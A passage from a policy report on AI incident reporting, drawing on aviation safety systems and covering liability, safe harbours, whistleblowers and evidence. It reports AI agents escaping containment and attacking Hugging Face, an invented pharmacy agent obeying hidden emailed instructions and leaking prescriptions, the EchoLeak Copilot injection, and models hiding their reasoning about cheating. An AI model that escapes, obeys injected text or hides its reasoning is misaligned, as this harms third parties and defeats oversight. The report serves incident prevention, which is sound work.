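An ASRS report doesn't replace legally required reports. US operators must still notify the NTSB immediately of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA, so it can investigate the regulator as well as the airline. It follows Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Under Annex 13, investigations aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can take part. There is no such arrangement for investigating an AI agent that runs in one country and does damage in another.

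ICAO also recommends publishing a final report within 12 months where possible (Wood, 2026, *NTSB Final Report*). The NTSB missed that target by less than three weeks for the January 2025 collision. Its investigators had to reconstruct the flights, run simulations and interview dozens of people, so a similar inquiry into an AI incident would probably finish too late to serve as a warning. Investigators can give urgent advice before they finish, however. Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to close part of a helicopter route when certain runways were in use, and the FAA removed that part from its charts three days later.

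However, the NTSB can't force the FAA to act. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, presented to Congress, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy (2026) describes an earlier refusal. After a 2019 collision in Alaska, the NTSB recommended that air tour operators in busy areas use equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue additional requirements for this technology.

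Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report problems to their own company, and the FAA agrees to limit penalties. In 2025, the programs that the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs for charter companies received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Often, more than one person reported the same event. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF said the cause could be seasonal traffic, better safety or less willingness to report. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought a drop in participation was more likely, because reports to NASA had stayed high.

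Airlines download recordings from routine flights and look for signs of trouble, such as an approach that was too fast. This data doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) pools it with employees' reports from many airlines, so analysts can find a hazard that appears only a few times at any one company.

### Europe's common system

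European aviation offers the closest precedent for linking AI incident databases, because it had to connect existing national databases. A 2003 directive required EU countries to collect and exchange reports of certain aviation incidents, but they did so in different ways and ended up with multiple databases. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015.

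The regulation covers events, including near misses and many flaws, that endanger people or aircraft or could do so if left uncorrected. Staff must report events on a fixed list within 72 hours and can report others voluntarily. If the airline finds a safety risk, it sends the national authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and usually a final one within three months. The authority keeps the report in its own database and sends a copy to the European Central Repository.

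This arrangement has a component for each of the four levels of interoperability:

| Level | European aviation | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | ECCAIRS, software that national authorities use to process reports | Prototypes and separate portals |
| Semantic | ADREP, ICAO's taxonomy for describing accidents and incidents | Several overlapping formats and taxonomies |
| Organisational | Designated staff at companies and authorities, with deadlines for passing reports on | Little routine exchange between regulators |
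| Legal | A duty to share reports, and limits on their use | Different confidentiality rules in each jurisdiction |

Most reporters never need to learn the taxonomy. Franklin explains in *External Contribution* that the online reporting portal creates a file in the ECCAIRS format when someone submits a report. A portal for AI incidents could do the same, so that a nurse, for example, could answer plain questions while the software fills in the codes.

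According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), the old rules removed so much identifying detail that safety authorities couldn't see crucial data. Countries also held back reports because they feared others would use them to compare safety records for commercial purposes. The 2014 regulation gave safety authorities full access to the data but let them use it only for safety. AI regulators may face the same problem if a country that hosts a large developer worries that sharing reports will help a foreign competitor.

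The regulation also protects people who report, through a principle called "just culture". Front-line staff should not be punished for actions, omissions or decisions in line with their experience and training, but the principle doesn't excuse gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. It would protect the OpenAI staff who advised on June 27 that the cyber evaluation need not stop, if that was a reasonable judgement for people with their training, but it would not protect someone who deleted the alert to hide it.

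In practice, just culture was the weakest part of the system. The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) identified 11 countries that had not appointed a body to enforce it. In small companies, colleagues could often tell from the circumstances who had filed an anonymized report.

The number of reports grew quickly. The central repository held 1.1 million at the end of 2014 and 2.5 million in 2019, with 31 countries contributing. The Commission found that the regulation had improved the completeness and quality of reports, but some problems remained:

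- Some organizations had no formal process for checking the quality of their data.
- The Commission had developed a common scheme for grading risk, but the work of defining it in EU law and arranging its use was unfinished.
- Most countries stored mandatory and voluntary reports together without distinguishing them, so the Commission couldn't tell how well companies were obeying the duty to report.
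- Some countries spent so much time collecting and processing detailed reports that they had little left for analysis.

An AI database could avoid the third problem with one extra field. The fourth is another reason to keep the core report short, and a reason not to judge a repository by its size, since reports that nobody reads don't help prevent incidents. The European accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the Commission couldn't separate the effect of reporting from other factors that made flying safer.

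### The collision near Washington

On January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. The helicopter was following a charted route that ran beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter over the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing plane.

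Several systems had recorded close encounters near the airport for years. Homendy gives these figures, some of which run slightly past the collision:

| Source | What it recorded | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and planes | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024, about 18 a year |
| Cockpit collision avoidance systems | Instructions to pilots to climb or descend | About 15 a month from April 2023 to March 2025 |
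| ARIA, the FAA's automated risk detection system | Planes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | About 390 a month from October 2021 to December 2024 |
| PDARS, an FAA system based on radar data | Planes within 500 feet of helicopters on two routes | 348 from January 2018 to February 2025 |

Gizmodo reports a total of 15,214, 85 of them serious, which is consistent with the ARIA average. (The 85 pilot reports are a separate count.) Many of the 15,214 were probably routine, because pilots near the airport often took responsibility for seeing and avoiding other aircraft themselves. The PDARS encounters are harder to explain as routine. Homendy's average of 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet fits about 62 months of data, not the 86 in the stated period, so some months may be missing. Either way, there were dozens of very close encounters a year.

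The FAA didn't act on these numbers, partly because nobody was tracking them. Before the collision, it had not used the PDARS data to count close encounters. ASIAS had access to the ARIA data and the cockpit warnings, but its analysts didn't actively monitor them.

FAA staff reviewed some events, but one at a time. ARIA flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, though pilots and controllers reported close calls in the same period. The reviews focused largely on whether someone had broken a rule. If two aircraft passed close together while both crews were following the rules, a reviewer could reasonably close the case, even if the route was dangerous.

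Some of the organizations that could have changed their operations lacked the data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the PDARS or ARIA data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had triggered warnings in airliners, and when one found out, it changed its procedures. OpenAI was similarly unaware in mid-July 2026, before it found that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

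Other people knew about the danger but couldn't get anyone to act. After a near collision in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation for why this didn't happen. The group also wanted to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for movements on the ground. Controllers told investigators they felt comfortable using their confidential reporting program, but some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired.

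The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It lists the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

The controllers had identified the location years before the crash. This weakens the defence that the important warnings were easy to pick out only in hindsight, although the FAA did have data on thousands of other events across the country.

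The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. AI regulators could adopt all three ideas for control near misses. They would also need a rule about who has to respond. For example, when the operator of a reporting system finds the same failure at several companies, the regulator could have 60 days to publish what it will do, or why it will do nothing. Without a rule like this, nobody might act on a pattern of failures even if AI developers reported every near miss.

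### How far the comparison with AI holds

ASRS works partly because pilots have a licence to lose. The FAA is the body that would suspend it, so it can easily offer leniency to pilots who report. AI engineers and frontier developers don't need licences. They have more reason to fear lawsuits, which a regulator can't waive, so proposals for AI focus on safe harbours. The comparison works better at some firms that only use AI. A nurse who relied on the faulty triage tool might worry about her nursing licence, and a licensing board could offer her much the same terms as the FAA offers pilots. This wouldn't work for a recruiter who relied on a faulty hiring tool, because recruiters don't need a licence.

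Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, so what one airline discovers often matters to many others. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, with a handful of developers behind most of the leading models, although a developer can change a model overnight, while an aircraft maker needs approval for a design change. Many thousands of firms with very different products use AI, but their reports are still worth combining if each report names the underlying model.

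The pilot in the example knew she had made a mistake because a controller had assigned her an altitude. Frontier developers have a comparable rule when they test an agent in a sealed environment, because it is not supposed to reach the internet. They have no such rule for how much a chatbot may flatter its users. A hospital has agreed procedures for treating chest pain, but it may have none for when a nurse should overrule the AI tool. It could write some with fairly little effort, and staff would then know what to report.

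A frontier developer's logs can contain more evidence than a flight recorder, including the model's written reasoning, and engineers can run the model again under the same conditions. But radar gives the authorities a record that the airline doesn't control, and AI has no general equivalent. Hugging Face's records of the intrusion came close, but only because the agents had broken into a company able to investigate it. Firms that use AI often have less evidence than developers, because their vendor may hold the most useful logs.

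Airlines have a strong shared interest in safety, because a crash can make passengers afraid to fly with any of them. Pilots are also on board when something goes wrong. Frontier developers share an interest in safety too, but a weaker one. The Hugging Face intrusion brought demands to regulate the whole industry, so each developer has a reason to want its competitors to be careful. But developers also compete to release models first, and an embarrassing report could send customers to a rival. The interest is weakest for firms whose AI tools harm people who aren't their customers. An employer may lose no business when its hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants, and the applicants may never find out. A purely voluntary system would probably collect few reports from such firms.

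ASRS also relies on a person noticing that something went wrong, but nobody can watch 1,200 agents at once. Frontier developers therefore have more to learn from aviation's automated data than from its confidential reports. They could use fixed definitions to count every time an agent gets past a barrier, and send the counts to someone outside the company. Confidential reporting would suit the nurses, recruiters and other staff who use AI tools and notice when the answers are wrong. It would also suit a developer's engineers, who may know that a colleague dismissed an alert too quickly, which an automatic count would not show.

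## Protecting reporters from liability without excusing harm

An AI company that reports a failure has to think about injured people, several regulators, prosecutors, shareholders and competitors, and nobody can promise leniency on behalf of all of them. By contrast, an airline pilot who reports a mistake mainly needs leniency from one agency.

Suppose a developer reports: "Our monitoring raised an alert on June 3. The engineer on duty took it for a false alarm, and the agent ran for nine more days." Other developers could use this report to decide which alerts deserve a second look, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it to prove that the company had a warning on June 3. Hoefer expects a collection of such reports to help courts tell foreseeable failures from new ones. Reading reports therefore also carries some legal risk, because a developer that has read about a failure elsewhere can hardly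 call it unforeseeable when its own agents repeat it.

### What a company risks by reporting

Civil suits are probably the largest risk for most companies. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the company didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If the supplier of the hospital triage tool reports that it had known for months that the tool underrated chest pain in women, that report gives the family of a woman who died much of the evidence it needs.

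The supplier may not know how much of the blame would fall on the hospital. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by rogue agents, or how careful developers have to be. Lawyers who can't estimate how much liability a report could create tend to advise against reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But companies take a greater risk by being candid when governments rely more on lawsuits to keep AI safe.

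European law is also becoming more favourable to claimants. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. If a company refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.

Regulators can also impose penalties. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that these could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. A company that advertised a safeguard and then reported that it had never worked would give the FTC evidence for a case against it. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

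Criminal liability is less likely but more frightening, because individuals can be charged. The main US law on computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. According to Just Security, OpenAI never intended its models to escape and attack other companies, so a prosecution over the Hugging Face intrusion would be difficult. But CNA notes that prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed an AI system's misconduct. The most important evidence for that argument would be records of early warnings and how staff responded to them, and a good incident report contains the same information.

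Listed companies have duties to investors too. Under US securities rules, they must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic filed papers in October for a planned stock market listing. Companies that sell shares to the public can be liable for material omissions from such filings, so shareholders could compare a confidential incident report with what the company told them. Employees of other companies who read the report might also hold inside information and would have to avoid trading on it.

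Sharing reports between rivals also raises concerns under competition law. US and EU law forbid agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging commercially sensitive information can be illegal or serve as evidence of such an agreement. The risk is greater in frontier AI because so few companies compete. A report that a developer's agents escaped through a particular service is a technical warning, but if the developer adds that it is delaying its next model by three months to fix the problem, rivals also learn that they could slow down without falling behind. If several developers agreed to wait, regulators could treat this as a restriction of competition even if the motive was safety.

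The fear of antitrust liability is probably greater than the risk. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption. But neither clearly covers a failure that involves no cyberattack, such as bias in a hiring tool, and Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed. In the meantime, an independent operator could receive the reports and remove prices, release dates and product plans before competitors see them.

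### Why legal privilege gives limited protection

Companies often have lawyers run the investigation after an incident, hoping to keep the findings out of court. In American law, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a plaintiff may be unable to get an engineer's memo to the company's lawyer but can still ask for the logs and question the engineer under oath.

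This approach failed for the bank Capital One after an intruder took data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for the report, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work and had paid the retainer as a business expense. It had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit.

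The retailer Target did better after its 2013 breach by running two investigations. One team from Verizon investigated on behalf of the payment card companies, while another helped Target's lawyers prepare for litigation. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's material, partly because the plaintiffs could get the facts from the first investigation. But it ordered Target to hand over the chief executive's email updates to the board because they weren't for legal advice.

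AI developers are likely to be in Capital One's position. A report that explains a failure to engineers has an obvious purpose besides litigation, and European rules require a root cause analysis whether or not anyone sues. Sharing a privileged report is also risky, because most US federal appeals courts hold that a company loses the privilege against everyone else if it voluntarily shows the document to the government. Giving it to competitors would be at least as risky, unless a statute preserves the privilege.

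A developer could copy Target and run two investigations, but this would harm safety. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who handle data breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who inside the company could read the findings, and sometimes discouraged written reports. If AI companies did the same, the staff repairing a model might never see the best account of why it failed.

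### When silence is cheaper

Whether a company reports depends partly on what it expects silence to cost. A simple model uses four quantities:

- *L* is the company's liability if the facts come out.
- *h* is the share of *L* that remains if the company reports the incident itself.
- *q* is the chance that someone discovers the incident without a report.
- *S* is the added penalty for concealing it.

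Reporting costs *hL* for certain. Silence costs *L* + *S*, but only if someone discovers the incident, so its expected cost is *q*(*L* + *S*). A company that cares only about expected cost reports if:

*hL* < *q*(*L* + *S*)

Say *L* is $10 million, *S* is $20 million and *q* is 0.2. Silence then costs 0.2 × $30 million, or $6 million on average. If reporting brings no protection, *h* is 1 and a report costs the full $10 million, so the company hides the incident. A government could change that in three ways:

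| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $6 million | Hides |
| Halve liability after a report (*h* = 0.5) | $5 million | $6 million | Reports |
| Double the chance of discovery (*q* = 0.4) | $10 million | $12 million | Reports |
| Raise the concealment penalty to $50 million | $10 million | $12 million | Reports |

Doubling the concealment penalty to $40 million would only make the two costs equal, because the company would still expect to escape the penalty four times in five. Raising the chance of discovery works better because it makes both the original liability and the penalty more likely, without reducing what the company owes. Spending public money on tracing agents to their developers might therefore do more good than raising fines that few companies ever pay.

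Dividing both sides by *L* gives *h* < *q*(1 + *S*/*L*), which shows how much protection the reporter of an incident needs. In the first example, *h* must be below 0.6. If a disaster raises *L* to $100 million while *S* and *q* stay the same, *h* must be below 0.24, because a fixed penalty for silence matters less when the liability is large. Penalties for concealment should therefore grow with the harm.

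Near misses also need strong protection, in their case because outsiders are unlikely to discover them. If *L* is only $1 million but outsiders have a 1% chance of finding out, staying silent costs the company $210,000 on average. It reports only if the law removes at least 79% of its liability.

In the model, the company knows about the incident. If the penalty for concealment applies only to companies that knew, one that never looks at its logs faces only *qL*, or $2 million in the first example. That is less than it would face by hiding the incident or by reporting it with half the liability removed. A safe harbour alone gives companies no reason to improve their monitoring, so it needs to be paired with a duty to monitor.

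The model also treats *h* as a discount, but a very candid report could push it above 1 by giving plaintiffs evidence they wouldn't otherwise have found. It leaves out customers, who may punish or reward a company for reporting, and the help the company might get from others with the same problem. And people within a company don't always have the same interests. The manager who decides whether to report may lose a bonus over the incident, while the shareholders would pay most of any later penalty.

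### Five ways to protect or compel reports

| Remedy | Claims by people harmed | Regulator's fines | Evidence for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the report as evidence | Remain | Remain, unless the law also restricts regulators | They lose the report but keep logs and witnesses |
| Reduce penalties | Remain | Fall | They keep all of it |
| Conditional safe harbour | Depends on the terms | Fall or disappear if the company meets the conditions | Depends on the terms |
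| Immunity | Disappear | Disappear | They have no claim to use it for |
| Penalize silence | Remain | Rise for companies that conceal | They probably get more, as more companies report |

An evidence bar keeps the report itself out of court but leaves the facts usable. The US cyber reporting law CIRCIA, whose final rule is still unfinished, contains a strong version. Plaintiffs won't be able to demand a company's report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, or use them as evidence. They will still be able to get records the company would have had anyway. Regulators generally won't be able to base enforcement on information they have only from the report. Similarly, US evidence rules already generally prevent plaintiffs from using an improvement made after an accident to prove negligence.

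The word "solely" is essential in any AI version. Without it, a company could attach its most damaging emails to the report and claim that the law now protected them. Even a well-drafted bar has a limit, because a plaintiff's lawyer who gets to read the report can learn from it which logs to ask for.

Regulators can offer smaller penalties without changing the rules for private lawsuits. Article 99(7) of the EU AI Act requires authorities to consider, when they set a fine, whether the company reported the violation itself, but a company can't know in advance how much this will save. A published discount, such as half off the fine for a complete report within 72 hours, would be easier to rely on. A discount might make little difference in California, where SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In the example above, removing $1 million from a liability of $10 million would still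 leave reporting more expensive than not reporting.

GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours before adopting them widely makes sense, because nobody seems to know how much of companies' silence comes from fear of liability and how much from embarrassment or poor monitoring. Pollution control offers a model for the conditions a safe harbour could set. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The company may still have to pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. An AI version could also require the company to preserve its logs and tell the people affected.

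*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also supports safe harbours that would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This could mean protecting a company from being sued for sending a report, for example by a supplier whose secrets it contained, or it could mean excusing the incident that the report describes. The narrower reading is easy to justify, but the broader one amounts to immunity, which would produce plenty of reports but leave injured people to bear the losses from the company's mistakes.

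For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests something like a bond, with developers paying a deposit before joining and getting it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A bond is simpler to collect than a fine because the operator already holds the money. But the operator can't keep the money until someone finds out that a developer hid an incident.

US authorities have penalized individuals as well as companies for concealing incidents. Uber concealed a 2016 breach that exposed data on 57 million people, and later paid $148 million to settle with US states. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation into the company and hiding a crime. But harsh penalties for silence could also lead companies to report everything to protect themselves.

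### Would protection excuse negligence?

A serious objection to safe harbours is that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, and victims often need the company's own account to prove their case. If a developer can dismiss several alerts, hurt someone and then avoid liability by filing a good report, careful competitors gain no advantage from the money they spent on safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed framework for regulating AI, treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the framework's other duties.

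In the example, a modest discount need not weaken deterrence much. Without protection, the company hides the incident and expects to lose $6 million. With *h* at 0.5 it reports and loses $5 million, so its incentive to prevent the incident falls by a sixth. With *h* at 0.59 it loses $5.9 million and still reports. Victims could even gain if all of *L* is compensation. With *h* at 0.5 they receive $5 million for every reported incident, compared with an average of $2 million for a hidden one, since they would get $10 million one time in five.

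But when the company would have reported anyway, the discount reduces victims' compensation without producing an extra report. If outsiders had a 50% chance of discovering the incident, silence would cost the company $15 million on average, so it would report without any protection. The discount would then cut victims' compensation from $10 million to $5 million. Lawmakers can reduce this loss by denying protection when the authorities or the victims already knew about the incident or were about to find out.

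Applying the discount only to fines would be better still. If *L* consisted of $5 million in compensation and $5 million in fines, a regulator that waived the fines would get the report, and victims would keep their full claim. This doesn't work when compensation makes up most of *L*, as it may in the United States. Governments should then rely more on detecting incidents and penalizing failures to report them than on reducing what victims can recover.

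The two sides also disagree about whether reports increase litigation. In *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, an article on the legal site Legal.io, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that plaintiffs could use mandatory reports against the companies that filed them. Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society, which wants a national database, replies that taking part can help a company show reasonable care, especially if it learned from earlier incidents. Each is probably right about some companies. A company that reports a problem and then fixes it has good evidence of care, but if it does nothing, plaintiffs can use the report to prove that it knew about the problem and carried on.

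A sensible law would treat near misses differently from incidents that hurt people. For near misses, where nobody needs compensation, it could bar the report from court and waive fines unless the conduct was deliberate or reckless. For incidents that hurt people, it could protect the candid analysis while preserving victims' right to compensation, and require the company to tell victims plainly what happened to them. For someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool, this notice would be more useful than a right to use the report, because they may not know that a tool was involved.

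### Employees who speak up

Employees and outside researchers can report what a company would rather hide, which raises *q* without any change in penalties. They also have more to lose than the company does. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for staff at AI companies, lists whistleblower protections now provided by California and EU law, but the protections work differently in each.

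SB 53 protects only certain safety staff, but they can report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the authorities without proving that anyone broke the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

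The EU protects many more people. Since August 2, 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and they can report directly to an authority. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous tips in November 2025. However, the directive protects reports of actual, suspected or likely breaches of the law, so it may not cover a near miss that broke no rule. Many important near misses will break no rule. A law that protected the same range of people as the EU's and covered reports of danger, as California's does, would close both gaps.

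Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from reporting even when the law protects them. In 2024 the press reported that under OpenAI's exit papers, former employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. US law limits such agreements in some cases. Companies can't use them to stop someone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible violation, and people who confidentially give the government a trade secret to report a suspected violation of the law are immune from trade secret claims. These protections don't clearly cover an engineer who has seen something dangerous but legal. Employment contracts could state that staff may take safety concerns to named authorities.

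### Researchers who test from outside

Companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that reveal flaws. *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* asks major developers to promise that they will neither sue good-faith researchers nor suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a project by closing an account, without going to court. According to the paper, the access programs that some companies run are an inadequate substitute for these promises because they are underfunded, include few kinds of researchers and depend on the company.

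A developer can make these promises only for itself. If a researcher tests an employer's hiring tool, the employer and the software company could still object, whatever the developer of the underlying model has promised. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the policy isn't law and doesn't stop private suits, and tests for bias or flattery may not count as security research.

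A legal duty to report would be stronger than a promise. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator could then tell an unhappy client that the law required the report. The draft also protects whistleblowers, but it is an early version and one of several competing proposals.

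### What companies can rely on now

As of December 2026, AI laws in California, New York and the EU do little to protect companies from the consequences of what they report. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask a court to order the developer to produce its copy. Neither state's law seems to bar reports from being used as evidence or promise smaller penalties for candor. EU authorities must keep reports confidential and can reduce some fines, but companies can still face private claims.

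The White House has sent mixed signals about holding companies responsible. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that in October Jay Clayton, the head of the White House AI task force, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". The task force is considering mandatory reporting and has until about February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. In November it asked agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents for at least 12 months, because strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect" on reporting.

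Accounts differ on who would benefit from the leniency. Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, describes it as relief for the victims of AI-powered attacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions options for helping critical infrastructure companies report without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, presents the leniency as an incentive for AI companies. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, leniency for victims alone would help only Hugging Face, while leniency for AI companies in general might also help OpenAI.

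Uren thinks it would be perverse to punish victims for security settings that were adequate a year ago, but would also like the policy to encourage better defences. The case for sparing a developer whose own agents attacked someone is weaker, and any leniency should depend on how quickly and fully the developer reported the attack. The task force can only ask agencies for leniency, and can't bind state attorneys general, courts or private plaintiffs.

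SAFE, the industry's proposed exchange, has even less power to protect its members. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the draft emphasizes learning over blame but leaves existing legal, contractual and regulatory duties in place. *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, notes that removing identities from reports is so far only a design principle. According to Axios, members would also have to preserve detailed records of what went wrong. Those records are useful for safety, but a court could order a member to hand them over.

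SAFE could still have its members promise not to sue one another over incidents they report promptly. That might have helped if OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been members in July. The promise would not prevent claims from patients, job applicants and others who never agreed to the exchange's rules.

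## Preserving evidence, finding causes and fixing AI systems

A first incident report normally covers only what people could see from outside. Before anyone can repair the system with confidence, somebody has to preserve the evidence, work out the causes and check that a change removes them. The records engineers need to find those causes are often the ones the company most fears seeing in court.

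### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence about an AI agent into three kinds:

- Activity logs cover everything that went into the agent and came out of it, including prompts, web pages, written reasoning and actions. They also cover the scaffolding, which is the software that filters the model's inputs and connects it to tools.
- System details include the exact version, records of how the developer trained it, a log of changes, and the settings needed to run it again.
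- Tool information covers which tools the agent could use, with what permissions, and what state they were in before and after.

Each kind of record is useful for testing only some explanations. A change log may show that an update weakened a filter, but it won't contain the web page that misled the agent. Records of the agent's reasoning and actions help test almost every explanation, but they are also among the most sensitive.

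Ezell and colleagues would therefore put only part of this material in the report, such as redacted logs and the exact version. Developers would keep the rest for investigators for a default period, which they could extend if an investigation began. They could keep logs longer for agents with risky access, such as the ability to make purchases. In 2025, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of all storage, which may make a full investigation impossible.

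### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues adapt methods that other industries use to study human error. They look for the causes of incidents involving AI agents in the system (its training, standing instructions and scaffolding), the context (the task, tools and information the agent encountered) and "cognitive errors". A cognitive error is a visible failure to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

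Take the invented Belgian pharmacy chain whose email agent obeyed hidden instructions and sent 212 customers' prescriptions to a stranger. Investigators might start with these possibilities:

| Group | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | An update broke the filter for hidden instructions | Change log, filter's own logs | Restore the filter |
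| System | Training didn't teach the model to distrust text in emails | Training records, the same email tried on other versions | Retrain the model |
| Context | The agent could open every customer's record | Tool permissions | Limit it to the customer it is answering |
| Cognitive error (understanding) | The agent took the stranger's instructions for the pharmacy's | Written reasoning | Mark outside text more clearly |
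| Cognitive error (decision) | The agent recognized the instructions as suspicious and obeyed anyway | Written reasoning | Require approval before it sends records |

Outsiders often can't get beyond such a list. Ezell and colleagues studied EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and couldn't tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognized them and complied anyway. With the logs and the record of changes, they could have answered that question and judged whether Microsoft's patch was adequate.

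A model's written reasoning has limits as evidence because it isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached its output. Developers can also make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behavior.

A stronger check is to run the agent again with one thing changed. Suppose investigators replay the pharmacy's email 200 times under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

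| Condition | Runs with a leak | Customers exposed per leak | Average exposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the day | 60 | 212 | 63.6 |
| Filter restored | 6 | 212 | 6.4 |
| Access limited to one customer | 58 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Both changes | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |

Limiting access hardly affects how often the agent obeys the stranger, but it prevents more of the harm than the filter does. An investigator who stopped after finding the broken filter would miss the more effective fix.

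### What the US agencies recommend

The US agencies' voluntary practices of October 2026 address many of the same points for companies that train and test agents. According to the National Law Review, companies should keep time-stamped logs that are hard to alter and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning. They should also preserve the model's weights, the test environment, and any actions that the controls rejected, as far as the investigation needs them. Rejected actions are useful because they can reveal what an agent was trying to do.

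The agencies also recommend keeping checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The model in use may have changed since the incident, and investigators can compare checkpoints to find out when a behavior appeared.

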